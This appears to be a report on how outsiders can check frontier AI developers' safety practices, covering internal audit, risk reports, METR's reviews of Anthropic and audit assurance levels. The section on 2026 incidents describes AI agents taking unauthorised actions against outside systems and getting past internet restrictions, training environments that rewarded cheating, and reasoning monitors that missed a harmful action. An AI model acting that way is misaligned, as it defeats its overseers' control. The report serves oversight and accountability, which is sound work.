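Raji and colleagues concede that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit, and warn against audits that become "acts of reputation management". They note that in industries where internal audit works well, it is one part of a larger set of required checks.

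### What developers say they have

In their ratings of twelve safety frameworks, Stelling and colleagues scored how each company described its internal oversight.

| Element | Highest score | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure for deciding whether to proceed with a model | 75% (six companies) | Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% |
| Executive risk officer | 75% (Anthropic) | Eight scored zero |
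| Board committee overseeing risk | 90% (OpenAI and Naver) | Nine scored 10% or less |
| Internal audit | 50% (Microsoft) | Seven scored zero |

Most of the companies explained how they would make decisions, but few explained how anyone would check whether they had followed the procedure. Seven, including OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and NVIDIA, had nothing on internal audit. Google DeepMind and xAI scored 10% on it, and Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 scored 25%.

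These figures describe only the text of the frameworks. Microsoft received 50% for stating that its framework is subject to the company's general governance procedures, "including independent internal audit". G42 received half as much for a more specific promise of internal audits to verify compliance with its policy. Stelling and colleagues marked it down because following a policy does not show that the policy controls the risk. That is a sound reason in a study of risk management, but G42's promise is more useful for checking whether a company keeps its commitments.

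OpenAI scored well on committees. Besides the Safety Advisory Group, it has a board committee that can demand information, and the board can reverse management's decisions. This gives the company people who can object, but unlike an auditor, who can inspect the records directly, a committee mostly sees what staff send it.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves some training and release decisions and also oversees how the company carries out its policy. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether this put the officer in the first line of defence or the second. The choice of officer adds to the doubt, since the role passed in October 2024 from the chief technology officer to the chief science officer, according to Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). An officer who is a co-founder has the standing to stop a launch, but one who helps to run the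 research is badly placed to check it independently.

Anthropic has since replaced the policy that Stelling and colleagues scored. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. By then it had also updated its procedure for handling reports of non-compliance, which now lets employees ask informally whether something might break the policy.

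### Anthropic's account of its own lapses

Anthropic published the results of its first compliance review in October 2024, a year after adopting its policy, and reported four lapses. It completed one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It replaced the policy's placeholder tests of autonomy with others it thought better, without updating the policy. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one area of risk, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the policy's safety margin, which was meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale.

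Anthropic judged that every lapse posed "minimal risk". It extended the interval to six months in response to the late tests and clarified the policy in response to the changed tests. For the missing margin, it noted in the new policy that its methods could not yet give confident predictions. It changed its practice instead of the rule only for the weak tests, by starting to track such omissions. Some of this was reasonable, since a rushed test may be worse than a late one. But a company that responds to most of its lapses by loosening or rewording the rule will have fewer lapses next time, whether or not its conduct improves.

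The weak tests were the most serious of the four lapses, because a test that does not draw out a model's full ability can make a dangerous model look safe. They also weaken the evidence that the other lapses were harmless. In the announcement, Anthropic wrote that it might have got "slightly better model performance" with standard techniques. It described these techniques as "basic" only in the longer note on its policy page.

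Anthropic made a much larger admission in its second Risk Report, on 14 August 2026. Over eleven months, it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors without its filters against biological weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic also downgraded its February verdict on its own safety. It had not previously noticed the gap in filtering, according to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

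Users could see the same kind of filter working in their own conversations, but they couldn't see whether it also worked for contractors. If someone had sent a forbidden question through every route to the model each quarter, they would probably have found the gap within three months.

### Whether admissions make a company more credible

There is little evidence on this, and most of it is opinion. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) called the August report "a moderately positive update overall", provided that Anthropic was not leaving out the worst. He would have expected mistakes at least as bad, but had not expected the company to disclose all of them. His view carries some weight because he was sceptical of the reports at first and had criticised Anthropic for breaking promises when it rewrote its policy, but he is only one reader, and an unusually attentive one.

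An admission shows that a control failed and suggests that the company is willing to disclose failures. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of candid companies have a serious lapse in a given year and 80% of those disclose it, so 24% of candid companies publish an admission. Among secretive companies, 50% have a lapse and 10% of those disclose it, so 5% publish one. Someone who starts with even odds that a company is candid should raise that probability to 83% (24/29) after an admission and lower it to 44% (76/171) after a year of silence. Silence is only weak evidence of secrecy here, because most candid companies had no serious lapse to admit.

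The result depends on secretive companies being reluctant to make the admission. Almost any company could comfortably admit to finishing its tests three days late, so Anthropic's 2024 disclosure that it had done so was weak evidence of candour. Admitting the filter gap was stronger evidence, because the gap was embarrassing and outsiders were unlikely to discover it. But the gap was also much stronger evidence of poor control than the late tests were. Readers could reasonably become more confident in Anthropic's next report, but they should become less confident in its filters.

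### Correcting course after the 2026 incidents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions against outside computer systems during security tests.

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August, as Nolan (2026) reported. It also isolated the research model at the centre of its incident and held back its largest planned training run while it validated its safeguards, according to a letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had restarted the run on 28 August. Axios reported that the company would also rewrite its safety rules.

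A pause delays a developer's work, so it is some evidence of seriousness. It is better evidence when the company states in advance the conditions for resuming work and someone else confirms that they have been met. By that standard, the hold on the large run, which OpenAI linked to validating safeguards, was more informative than a pause described by its length. The release check apparently worked for GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI later shelved, but the problem persisted, as that model also had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

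Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had paused some AI training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Most of that training had already resumed, so outsiders could not observe the pause and have to rely on the company's account.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists in fair detail what the company paused and the conditions for restarting. Anthropic paused outside security tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own security tests. It resumed them after adding a monitor that blocks attempts to leave the test environment and alerts a person. Outside testers also had to commit to new rules on isolation and supervision. For several weeks, Anthropic also paused the riskier environments used in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. Some of these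 stayed closed until staff could review them by hand.

Anthropic had made a larger correction in April, before the incidents came to light. It was creating training environments faster than it could vet them, and some rewarded models for cheating. It froze all changes for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, and reinstated them only after their owners had fixed them and a rebuilt review process had recertified them. Around the same time, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet set criteria before going back, but Anthropic did not list the criteria. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented the reassignment as part of the response to the incidents, but by Anthropic's account most teams had met their criteria by early summer.

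The April work resembles the first two of the three lines, with owners fixing their environments and a separate team certifying them. Anthropic admitted that the second line sometimes failed because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms and left flawed environments in training. An internal auditor could have caught this by rechecking a sample of the dismissed warnings. Anthropic described no such role, although it planned an independent review by METR. In this work, Anthropic also overlooked security tests run by outside partners, where the incidents happened.

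In July Anthropic reported three incidents after searching about 141,000 records of tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. In September it corrected that account, because the search had missed some relevant records, one of which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic had begun the July search only after OpenAI's disclosure, and it found the missing records while assembling material for METR, so outside pressure contributed to both discoveries. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as severe. It also withdrew its earlier suggestion that the incidents were mainly operational failures, saying it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

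In a letter, Representative Casar's office asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments, and "who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them". It also asked again whether anyone had noticed unusual activity before 23 July, a question Anthropic's earlier reply had left unanswered.

Anthropic has tested some of its corrections. In a simulation of the most serious incident, the model involved took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. A second set of monitors, which review a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed that incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify its actions as having no real consequences. Anthropic is still working on that fault.

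## Safety documents and outside reviews of them

Most of what outsiders know about a developer's tests, lapses and corrections comes from the developer's own documents. A system card covers one model. Risk reports are issued at regular intervals and make a broader argument about how dangerous the developer's models and practices currently are. A safety case covers one system in one use and ties each claim to evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an argument that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context".

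### One claim in three documents

In February 2026, Anthropic claimed that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. A model that could do this work might speed up AI development so much that no one could keep it safe. Anthropic could no longer settle the question with its automated tests, because its models had reached the top of the scale on most of them. The company relied mainly on a survey of sixteen employees, who judged whether better tools could turn the model into a "drop-in replacement" for a new researcher within three months.

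Anthropic reported in the system card that three employees had first said the replacement was likely, and two that it was already possible. Their answers changed after Anthropic contacted them, and it wrote that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model. Readers of the card learn how one model did on one test and that almost a third of the respondents first gave the worrying answer, but they cannot tell how dangerous the model is in Anthropic's hands, because that also depends on what staff let it do and on the safeguards around it.

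In the risk report, Anthropic wrote that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined", and concluded from this survey result that the model could not fully automate AI research. It also treated AI research as an early indicator for other dangerous fields, and therefore judged the risk of a catastrophe from automated research to be very low for Opus 4.6 and every less capable Anthropic model. This conclusion is much more useful to the public than a survey result, but it is no better supported than the weakest step in the reasoning behind it.

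A safety case for the same claim might contain the following parts. The contents are illustrative.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Main claim | For the next three months, Anthropic can use Opus 4.6 in its own research without an unacceptable risk that the model automates that research. |
| Supporting claim | The model cannot replace an entry-level researcher, even with modest improvements to its tools. |
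| Evidence | Staff estimates, given as percentages, and trials on research tasks that take a person several weeks |
| Assumptions | The staff had used the model enough to judge it. The trials drew out its full ability. Partial automation would not speed up research dangerously. |
| Grounds for withdrawal | The model completes one of the long tasks without help. |

The assumption about partial automation is open to dispute. Research could still accelerate enormously if models ran every experiment and people only chose the direction of the work. Someone writing a risk report can overlook such an assumption. The format of a safety case makes it harder to overlook, but doesn't ensure that the assumption is true or help with dangers that nobody has thought of.

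A safety case has to be written before the decision it supports. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. A system card, by contrast, often describes a decision the company has already made.

### Late cards and falling transparency scores

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 in a release it considered experimental, and published the model card about three weeks later, on 16 April. Google said it had already tested the model for safety. The White House commitments set no deadline for such reports, so Google arguably kept its promise to publish them.

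The delay still removed much of the card's value. Customers could not consult it when they started using the model, and critics could not object to a weak test before the launch. A late card also leaves outsiders unsure whether the company finished its tests before or after the release. Google could have removed that doubt by including the date of each test.

Developers have also become less open about how they build their models, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, after rising the year before. Meta dropped from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque*. Companies disclosed least about their training data and computing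 power.

The two averages come from different tests. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added indicators, made several others stricter, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time. These four newcomers alone can't explain the fall. If the other nine companies had averaged 58, the newcomers would have needed scores of about zero to bring the overall average down to 40. The stricter indicators may explain part of the fall, but the published averages don't show how much.

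The index is also only a rough guide to safety. A company can lose points for hiding where it bought its training data, but those lost points tell outsiders little about whether it tested for biological dangers. The index is better evidence of a company's general willingness to let outsiders see its work.

### What METR saw and how it asked questions

Outside review can make up for some of this secrecy. Anthropic let METR review three of its risk documents using material the public had not seen. Two concerned sabotage risk, the danger that a model acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. The third was the section on automated research in the February 2026 risk report.

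Anthropic released the earliest of these documents "as practice" for possible future obligations, as it explained in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The outside review began on 20 August 2025 and ended in late October. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small team received the unredacted report, a critical review by Anthropic staff, sample data from earlier tests, and the internal evidence used to decide that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed a capability threshold. The team could question Anthropic staff in a shared Slack channel and talk to Apollo Research about its tests of an early version of the model.

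METR also sent Anthropic an assurance checklist of assumptions that METR's assessment depended on. One was that METR knew of every special tool or setting that improved the model's performance. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each assumption and briefly explain why. METR asked the company to let employees see the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

To test the answers, METR then asked to interview employees who had not read them. Anthropic invited volunteers on Slack and allowed METR to contact them and other staff privately. Such interviews are a good way to catch a misleading answer because the employees don't know what the company has said. But METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is little evidence about a checklist that covers several teams' work.

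METR found an error by asking written questions. Anthropic had answered that a certain kind of pressure on the model during training was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of relevant breaches of its policy. METR could not check that answer or directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much its models differed in computing power.

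METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions about the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 between February and March 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) marks the objections that METR dropped or softened after a private answer. Readers can see that METR changed its mind, but they often can't see the information that persuaded it. In one exchange, Anthropic admitted that an experiment had methodological problems and that the model had probably done worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability, but slightly more inclined to suspect errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

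### How METR judged the redactions

METR used the same four criteria to judge what Anthropic had removed from the two sabotage reports.

| Criterion | October 2025 review | March 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: how much is missing, and what kind of material | Small technical details, each marked in the text | Five passages, each with a footnote |
| Justification: whether the stated reason fits | The reasons, misuse and commercial sensitivity, fitted | The reasons mostly fitted, but METR would have added "operational security" to one |
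| Balance: the company's interest against the public's | Reasonable, with little or no public benefit from disclosure | Reasonable, though Anthropic could have published part of one passage at little cost |
| Materiality: whether the missing text affects the reviewer's view | Some of it did | It had little influence |

Outsiders most need to know whether the withheld information is material to the conclusion, because a company can have an excellent commercial reason for removing the one fact that its argument depends on. In October 2025, METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold its estimates of computing power and some details of how two models differed, even though those facts had influenced METR's assessment. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic stated in the public report that it had shared such an estimate, so readers could see where they were relying on METR's word. METR's own *Frontier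 Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four developers, later included a short statement about materiality.

The criteria for redactions apply only to text that a company wrote and then removed, so a company could get a favourable verdict by leaving awkward material out of the draft. In March 2026, METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have included information it had shared only privately. The section on automated research had no redactions, yet it relied heavily on internal tests and a survey that Anthropic had not published in full.

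Anthropic read METR's reviews before publication under a nondisclosure agreement. It requested no changes to the October 2025 review. In March 2026, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about Anthropic's training methods, and said the change did not affect its major conclusions.

Anthropic could also veto publication of both 2026 reviews altogether, an arrangement that METR says it wants to end. A company with a veto could block every unfavourable review. Anthropic reduced that danger by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so people would notice if it never appeared.

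### Agreement with the conclusions but not the arguments

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in all three reviews. Its confidence in the supporting argument varied a lot more.

In October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's report and found the evidence strong enough to show that the risk of sabotage was very low. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant and seventeen minor issues. The final version listed three significant and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had improved its report. Two of the remaining significant issues concerned Anthropic's confidence in what its tests could rule out, and the third concerned missing information about how it had judged the difficulty of certain harmful actions.

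METR again agreed in March 2026 that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but was uncertain about one of Anthropic's four main supporting claims. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

The argument about automated research did worst in outside review. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) judged the evidence inadequate to establish the conclusion. It objected mainly to the survey of employees, in which the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all sixteen respondents had privately put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could have published the same result. Employees could also see from the survey's title and opening line that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had crossed a threshold, which may have encouraged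 reassuring answers. Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers suggested more danger. METR found no sign of strong pressure in summaries of those conversations, but it had not seen the conversations themselves.

Anthropic had also miscounted. One of the five employees it contacted never directly answered the question, so Anthropic was wrong to write that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. METR missed this in March and wrote that all five had changed their answers. It learned of the missing answer only after Anthropic shared more details of the follow-up, so a reader with both public documents would have had little chance of finding the mistake.

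METR published one review of the text as it stood and another that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and advised readers to use the original (METR, 2026). This practice is valuable because a review of the corrected text alone would have left the error out of the record.

METR still accepted that the risk was very low because it had other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any dangerous field of research. Without that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. Much of the evidence became available only after the release. The company's conclusion was probably right, but its written argument did not justify the confidence Anthropic expressed at the time.

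Nothing guarantees that outsiders will review the next report. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic, in its current policy, promises only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public reviews. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested such a review of the August 2026 risk report but had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote about the report.

### OpenAI's plan for safety cases before training

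OpenAI proposed that the written argument come earlier. It wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, on 28 September 2026, that "structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

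*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by Bu Shuqing on a Chinese financial news site, describes several useful checks in OpenAI's training safety guidelines. After the training team finishes its safety case, someone outside that team looks for holes in it and writes a dissent report, which includes an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond to the report. Senior research and safety leaders and the chief scientist then review the case, and each can veto the run. If a new problem undermines the safety case, OpenAI is supposed to pause the affected training. Auditors should have enough access to check whether the case is valid.

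OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Their wording, "should be required", is also weaker than "we require", and a company can fall short of a north star indefinitely without breaking a promise. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz thought the plan would be "miles ahead of where we are today" if OpenAI fully implemented it, but he was not sure it would be enough.

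An early test of this position came within days. OpenAI had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after an agent got past its internet restrictions on 20 September. The halt lasted eleven days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI therefore resumed this work on about 1 October at the earliest, after publishing its position. If it followed that position, it should have a safety case for each frontier reinforcement learning run it restarted, dated before the restart.

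On 18 November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next of three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. This trigger differs from the one in September. A training run can continue for months within the research stage, so a review at the end of that stage would not show that a safety case came before the training.

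OpenAI could keep the technical details private and still prove that it follows the September position. It could give an outside auditor a complete list of frontier runs, with the date each began or resumed. The auditor could then match every run to a safety case, a dissent report and the leaders' decisions. The list has to be complete because OpenAI could otherwise leave out the runs with bad paperwork. If no dissent report had ever stopped or changed a run, the auditor would need to read several of them to judge whether their writers had really tried.

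On 30 November, OpenAI proposed a similar principle for the whole industry, saying that developers should show they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). It gave the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards. Evidence of OpenAI's own practice is therefore more important, since rivals are unlikely to accept a burdensome rule if they can't tell whether OpenAI follows it.

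### Whether long documents improve safety

A long safety document can look rigorous even if its reasoning is poor. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is 186 pages long (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*). Few people will read all of it, and many who don't may take its length as a sign of care. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic conceded versions of his objections at several points but did not change its conclusions.

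Other industries have had the same problem with much worse results. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all fourteen people on board died. The official review, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for thirty years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork.

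METR relied on weeks and months of public use without a major incident. This evidence has some of the same weakness, because a quiet period is weak evidence about rare disasters. But METR was open about how much it relied on this evidence, and used it partly to judge what the model could do. The evidence is better for that purpose, because many users would have tried to automate their work, and some would have reported it if they had succeeded.

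Defenders of written arguments can reply that critics need something specific to refute, and METR's reviews support this. Anthropic had to commit to a sentence about sixteen employees, which METR could compare with the answers. METR would have had much less to check if a spokesperson had merely said that staff were not worried. Anthropic also corrected or clarified many passages because of METR's objections.

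This defence works only if a capable critic has the time and access to find the mistakes. A reader could not have found the miscounted answer from the public text alone. METR also accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion in every review, so the reviews don't show how Anthropic would respond if a reviewer rejected it. A company will find it much easier to accept criticism of its reasoning than a finding that its model is too dangerous to use.

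A safety document is better judged by whether the developer says what evidence would change its conclusion than by its length. METR asked Anthropic to do this in October 2025, and in March 2026 METR still found too few testable predictions about the long tasks that Opus 4.6 could complete. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". If it had said in February what results would lead to such a change, outsiders could have checked whether it made the change on time.

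## Third-party compliance reviews and audits

A developer can argue well about its risks and still skip procedures its safety framework requires, so outsiders also need someone to check what it does. In late September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, pledged in a White House document to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The pledge lets each company choose between an auditor and an evaluator, although the two do different jobs.

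Suppose a developer has promised to test each new model for dangerous biological abilities before launch. An evaluator would test a model for these abilities herself. A compliance reviewer would look for a dated test report for every launch. An auditor of the whole organisation would also check whether the company's test is good enough, who can overrule the result, and which unreleased models staff already use.

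A good test result can't replace these wider checks. In their January 2026 proposal for auditing frontier developers, Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to treat a finding about one part of a company as a finding about the whole. Developers run many models at once, including research versions and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product, so an auditor who examines only the best-behaved model may misjudge the company even if they describe that model correctly.

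Some questions about how a developer is run cannot be answered by testing its models. For example, the Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives, and recommended an independent audit.

### The design of a compliance review

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) describes how a company could commission an outside review of whether it follows its own framework. Anthropic and G42 had already promised such reviews. The proposed reviews are voluntary, so the company chooses most of the terms.

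No existing type of firm has all the necessary skills. Homewood and colleagues rate the Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) highly for managing risk, reviewing compliance and handling secrets, but poorly for knowledge of AI. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research know AI well but had never carried out a compliance review. The obvious solution is for an accounting firm to lead the review and subcontract to an evaluation firm. Law firms are another option because they are good at interviewing staff. Legal privilege can also protect their findings, though this may benefit the company more than the public.

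Reviewers' access to evidence matters at least as much as who they are. In the earlier fictional example, the developer's engineers trained a model for six more days after its biological test. A reviewer limited to organisation charts and board minutes would learn that the company had a head of biological testing. If she could also see approval records, she would find a signed form stating that testing was complete. She would probably discover the extra training only by interviewing engineers or checking system logs.

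Companies have a legitimate security reason to limit reviewers' access. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents involving third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. They suggest vetting reviewers and recording which files they open.

The reviewer also needs a way to judge compliance. She can grade each sentence of the framework directly, which is cheap but difficult when a company has promised "appropriate" safeguards. Alternatively, the company or a firm it hires can translate each commitment into controls that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. Homewood and colleagues give the example of keeping a safety case accurate after a model's release. They list five controls:

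- two named staff who monitor the safety case
- a procedure for escalating incidents
- a system for sorting user feedback
- a quarterly review of threats
- a meeting after each release

A company could have all five controls and still have an outdated safety case if nobody at the meetings noticed the problem. The reviewer should therefore check whether the controls are enough to fulfil the commitment, particularly if the company wrote them itself.

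Reviewers could also grade the maturity of each process on a scale from one to five. For a promise to forecast dangerous capabilities, the scale runs from little or no forecasting to consistently matching the best forecasters. Homewood and colleagues think such grading probably goes beyond a compliance review, which only needs to check whether the company meets a single standard.

They combine these choices into three versions of a review.

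| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm with an evaluation firm | Big Four firm with several kinds of specialist |
| Information | Organisation charts, minutes and public documents | Internal procedures and staff interviews as well | Day-to-day operations and technical systems as well |
| Method | Grade the framework's own wording | A small set of controls | A detailed set of controls |
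| Publication | The fact that a review took place | The overall result, with a summary for selected outsiders | A public summary, with details for selected outsiders |
| Response to failure | No delay to any work | Delay some work until a few key areas comply | Delay some work until a wider set of key areas complies |
| Timing | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

A minimalist compliance review is weak evidence that a company keeps its commitments. An accounting firm with little knowledge of AI reads high-level documents, and the company can decide whether to reveal the result. Almost any developer, however careless, could manage that. The more ambitious version is much better, mainly because reviewers talk to staff and the public learns whether the company passed.

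Even then, the company could decide which findings to accept before any delay applied, so it could avoid waiting by disputing every awkward finding. Several major releases could also go ahead between annual reviews. Homewood and colleagues considered reviews before each release but left them out of all three versions because of the burden on companies with several models. The advantage of such reviews would be that staff tend to behave better when they expect a reviewer.

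Employees may also keep quiet because they fear retaliation or because their shares will be worth more if the launch goes ahead. Private interviews and anonymous surveys can help, but in a small team a manager may easily guess who mentioned the six days of extra training.

### Four levels of assurance

A published verdict is of little use unless readers know how thorough the review was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. An audit at a high level could still find that a company's safeguards are poor, so the level alone doesn't show that the company is safe.

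| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months with one system, mostly through the interface that customers' software uses, plus a few internal documents | Most of what the company states about itself | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months, with some access to the inside of key systems, unredacted safety cases, decision records and staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
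| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to all models and to relevant staff and messages | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with several independent teams, tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | That nobody has invented an entirely new way to cheat or found an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

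Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are very uncertain.

The levels are easiest to understand through an example. A developer might state that it has never trained or used a model above its danger threshold without the promised safeguards, which is close to what the Seoul signatories committed to.

At AAL-1, an auditor could test one model with its filters switched off and report that she found no sign of the dangerous ability. She would be relying on the company's word that customers receive the same model and that the company does not have a more dangerous one. At AAL-2, she could confirm that the tested model matches the deployed one, repeat some of the company's own tests, and read the records of several release decisions. She could then report that those decisions followed the rule. She still could not confirm the word "never" in the claim, because she would know nothing about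 the decisions she had not sampled or about a training run that nobody mentioned.

An AAL-3 auditor would see every major training run as it happened and could support nearly the whole claim for the period of the audit. A very suspicious reader might still worry that the company had tampered with the monitoring. AAL-4 should satisfy even that reader. Brundage and colleagues designed it with agreements between rivals such as the United States and China in mind.

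Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for every frontier developer because evaluators can already do it and it is better than self-assessment. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, which they illustratively define as companies that have produced a system in the past year that was within three months of the state of the art. These companies are likely to encounter new dangers first, so a mistaken audit could do more harm there. The recommended levels reflect a judgement about costs and risks, and Brundage and colleagues don't claim to have calculated them.

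#### Why the higher levels are out of reach

AAL-3 and AAL-4 are hard to reach mainly because an auditor must show that nothing important is missing. An engineer can disable a safeguard with a small change, or carry out a model's weights on a USB stick. One remedy is to account for the company's computing power, since a large hidden training run would use a lot of it.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and its records explain 97% of their use over 90 days. The unexplained 3% is 270,000 chip-days, equivalent to 3,000 chips running throughout. An auditor could rule out a very large secret run, but not one that fitted on 3,000 chips. To rule out smaller runs, she would need much better records and some way to know that the company had not invented them.

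An outside auditor needs the information that a company most wants to protect. Researchers have tested methods that let an evaluator examine a model without seeing its confidential details or revealing the test questions to the developer. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute took part in one trial, but trials so far have used only small models that were not in commercial use.

A company can change its systems minutes after an auditor has approved them, so the checks have to be continuous. Auditors could use automated monitoring or work inside the company, as in the embedded pilots of 2026. Brundage and colleagues guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if major investment began soon.

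### What outsiders have done so far

Brundage and colleagues count METR's October 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic's documents used similar evidence, including private answers from the company, and would plausibly belong at the same level. OpenAI let outside experts criticise its risk assessment for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it released, and showed them earlier drafts. These are useful precedents, but none of them judged whether a developer had followed its whole framework.

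Brundage has since launched AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes auditing. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he wrote that it planned pilot audits but did not aim to become the industry's auditor. Others will have to fill that role, and there are few candidates. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI, many of them in government institutes.

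The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, takes a narrower view of what outsiders should do. Its report on third-party assessments describes three uses for them: confirming a developer's tests by repeating them or examining the reasoning, running different tests, and providing expertise that the developer lacks. The report explicitly excludes broader auditing and regulatory compliance assessments.

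Some of this caution is justified. The Forum points out that few organisations can do the work securely, and that evaluators' results are hard to compare without technical standards. Even repeating a test can require a near-identical model and the exact original prompts. Audits would face the same problems, so it makes sense to solve them early.

But the Forum lets the developer decide the timing and depth of each assessment, and recommends giving assessors only the information they need. It also allows sufficiently independent company staff to carry out some open-ended assessments, though Brundage and colleagues would not accept them as independent. Under the Forum's approach, an outsider could have confirmed that OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.3-Codex were sound, but would have had no mandate to decide whether the framework required the safeguards that OpenAI had left out.

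### Does payment by the company make auditors lenient?

Developers would normally choose and pay their own auditors. Critics of this arrangement usually cite Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from the company. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) warn that many AI evaluators are small and could easily become dependent on the developers they assess.

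To measure whether auditors are more lenient when the companies they audit pay them, someone would have to change the payment arrangement for some companies at random and leave the others alone. Enron is a poor test because companies pay nearly all financial auditors, including the good ones, and only the failures become famous. Comparing lenient and strict auditors doesn't answer the question either, because companies with something to hide may seek out lenient ones.

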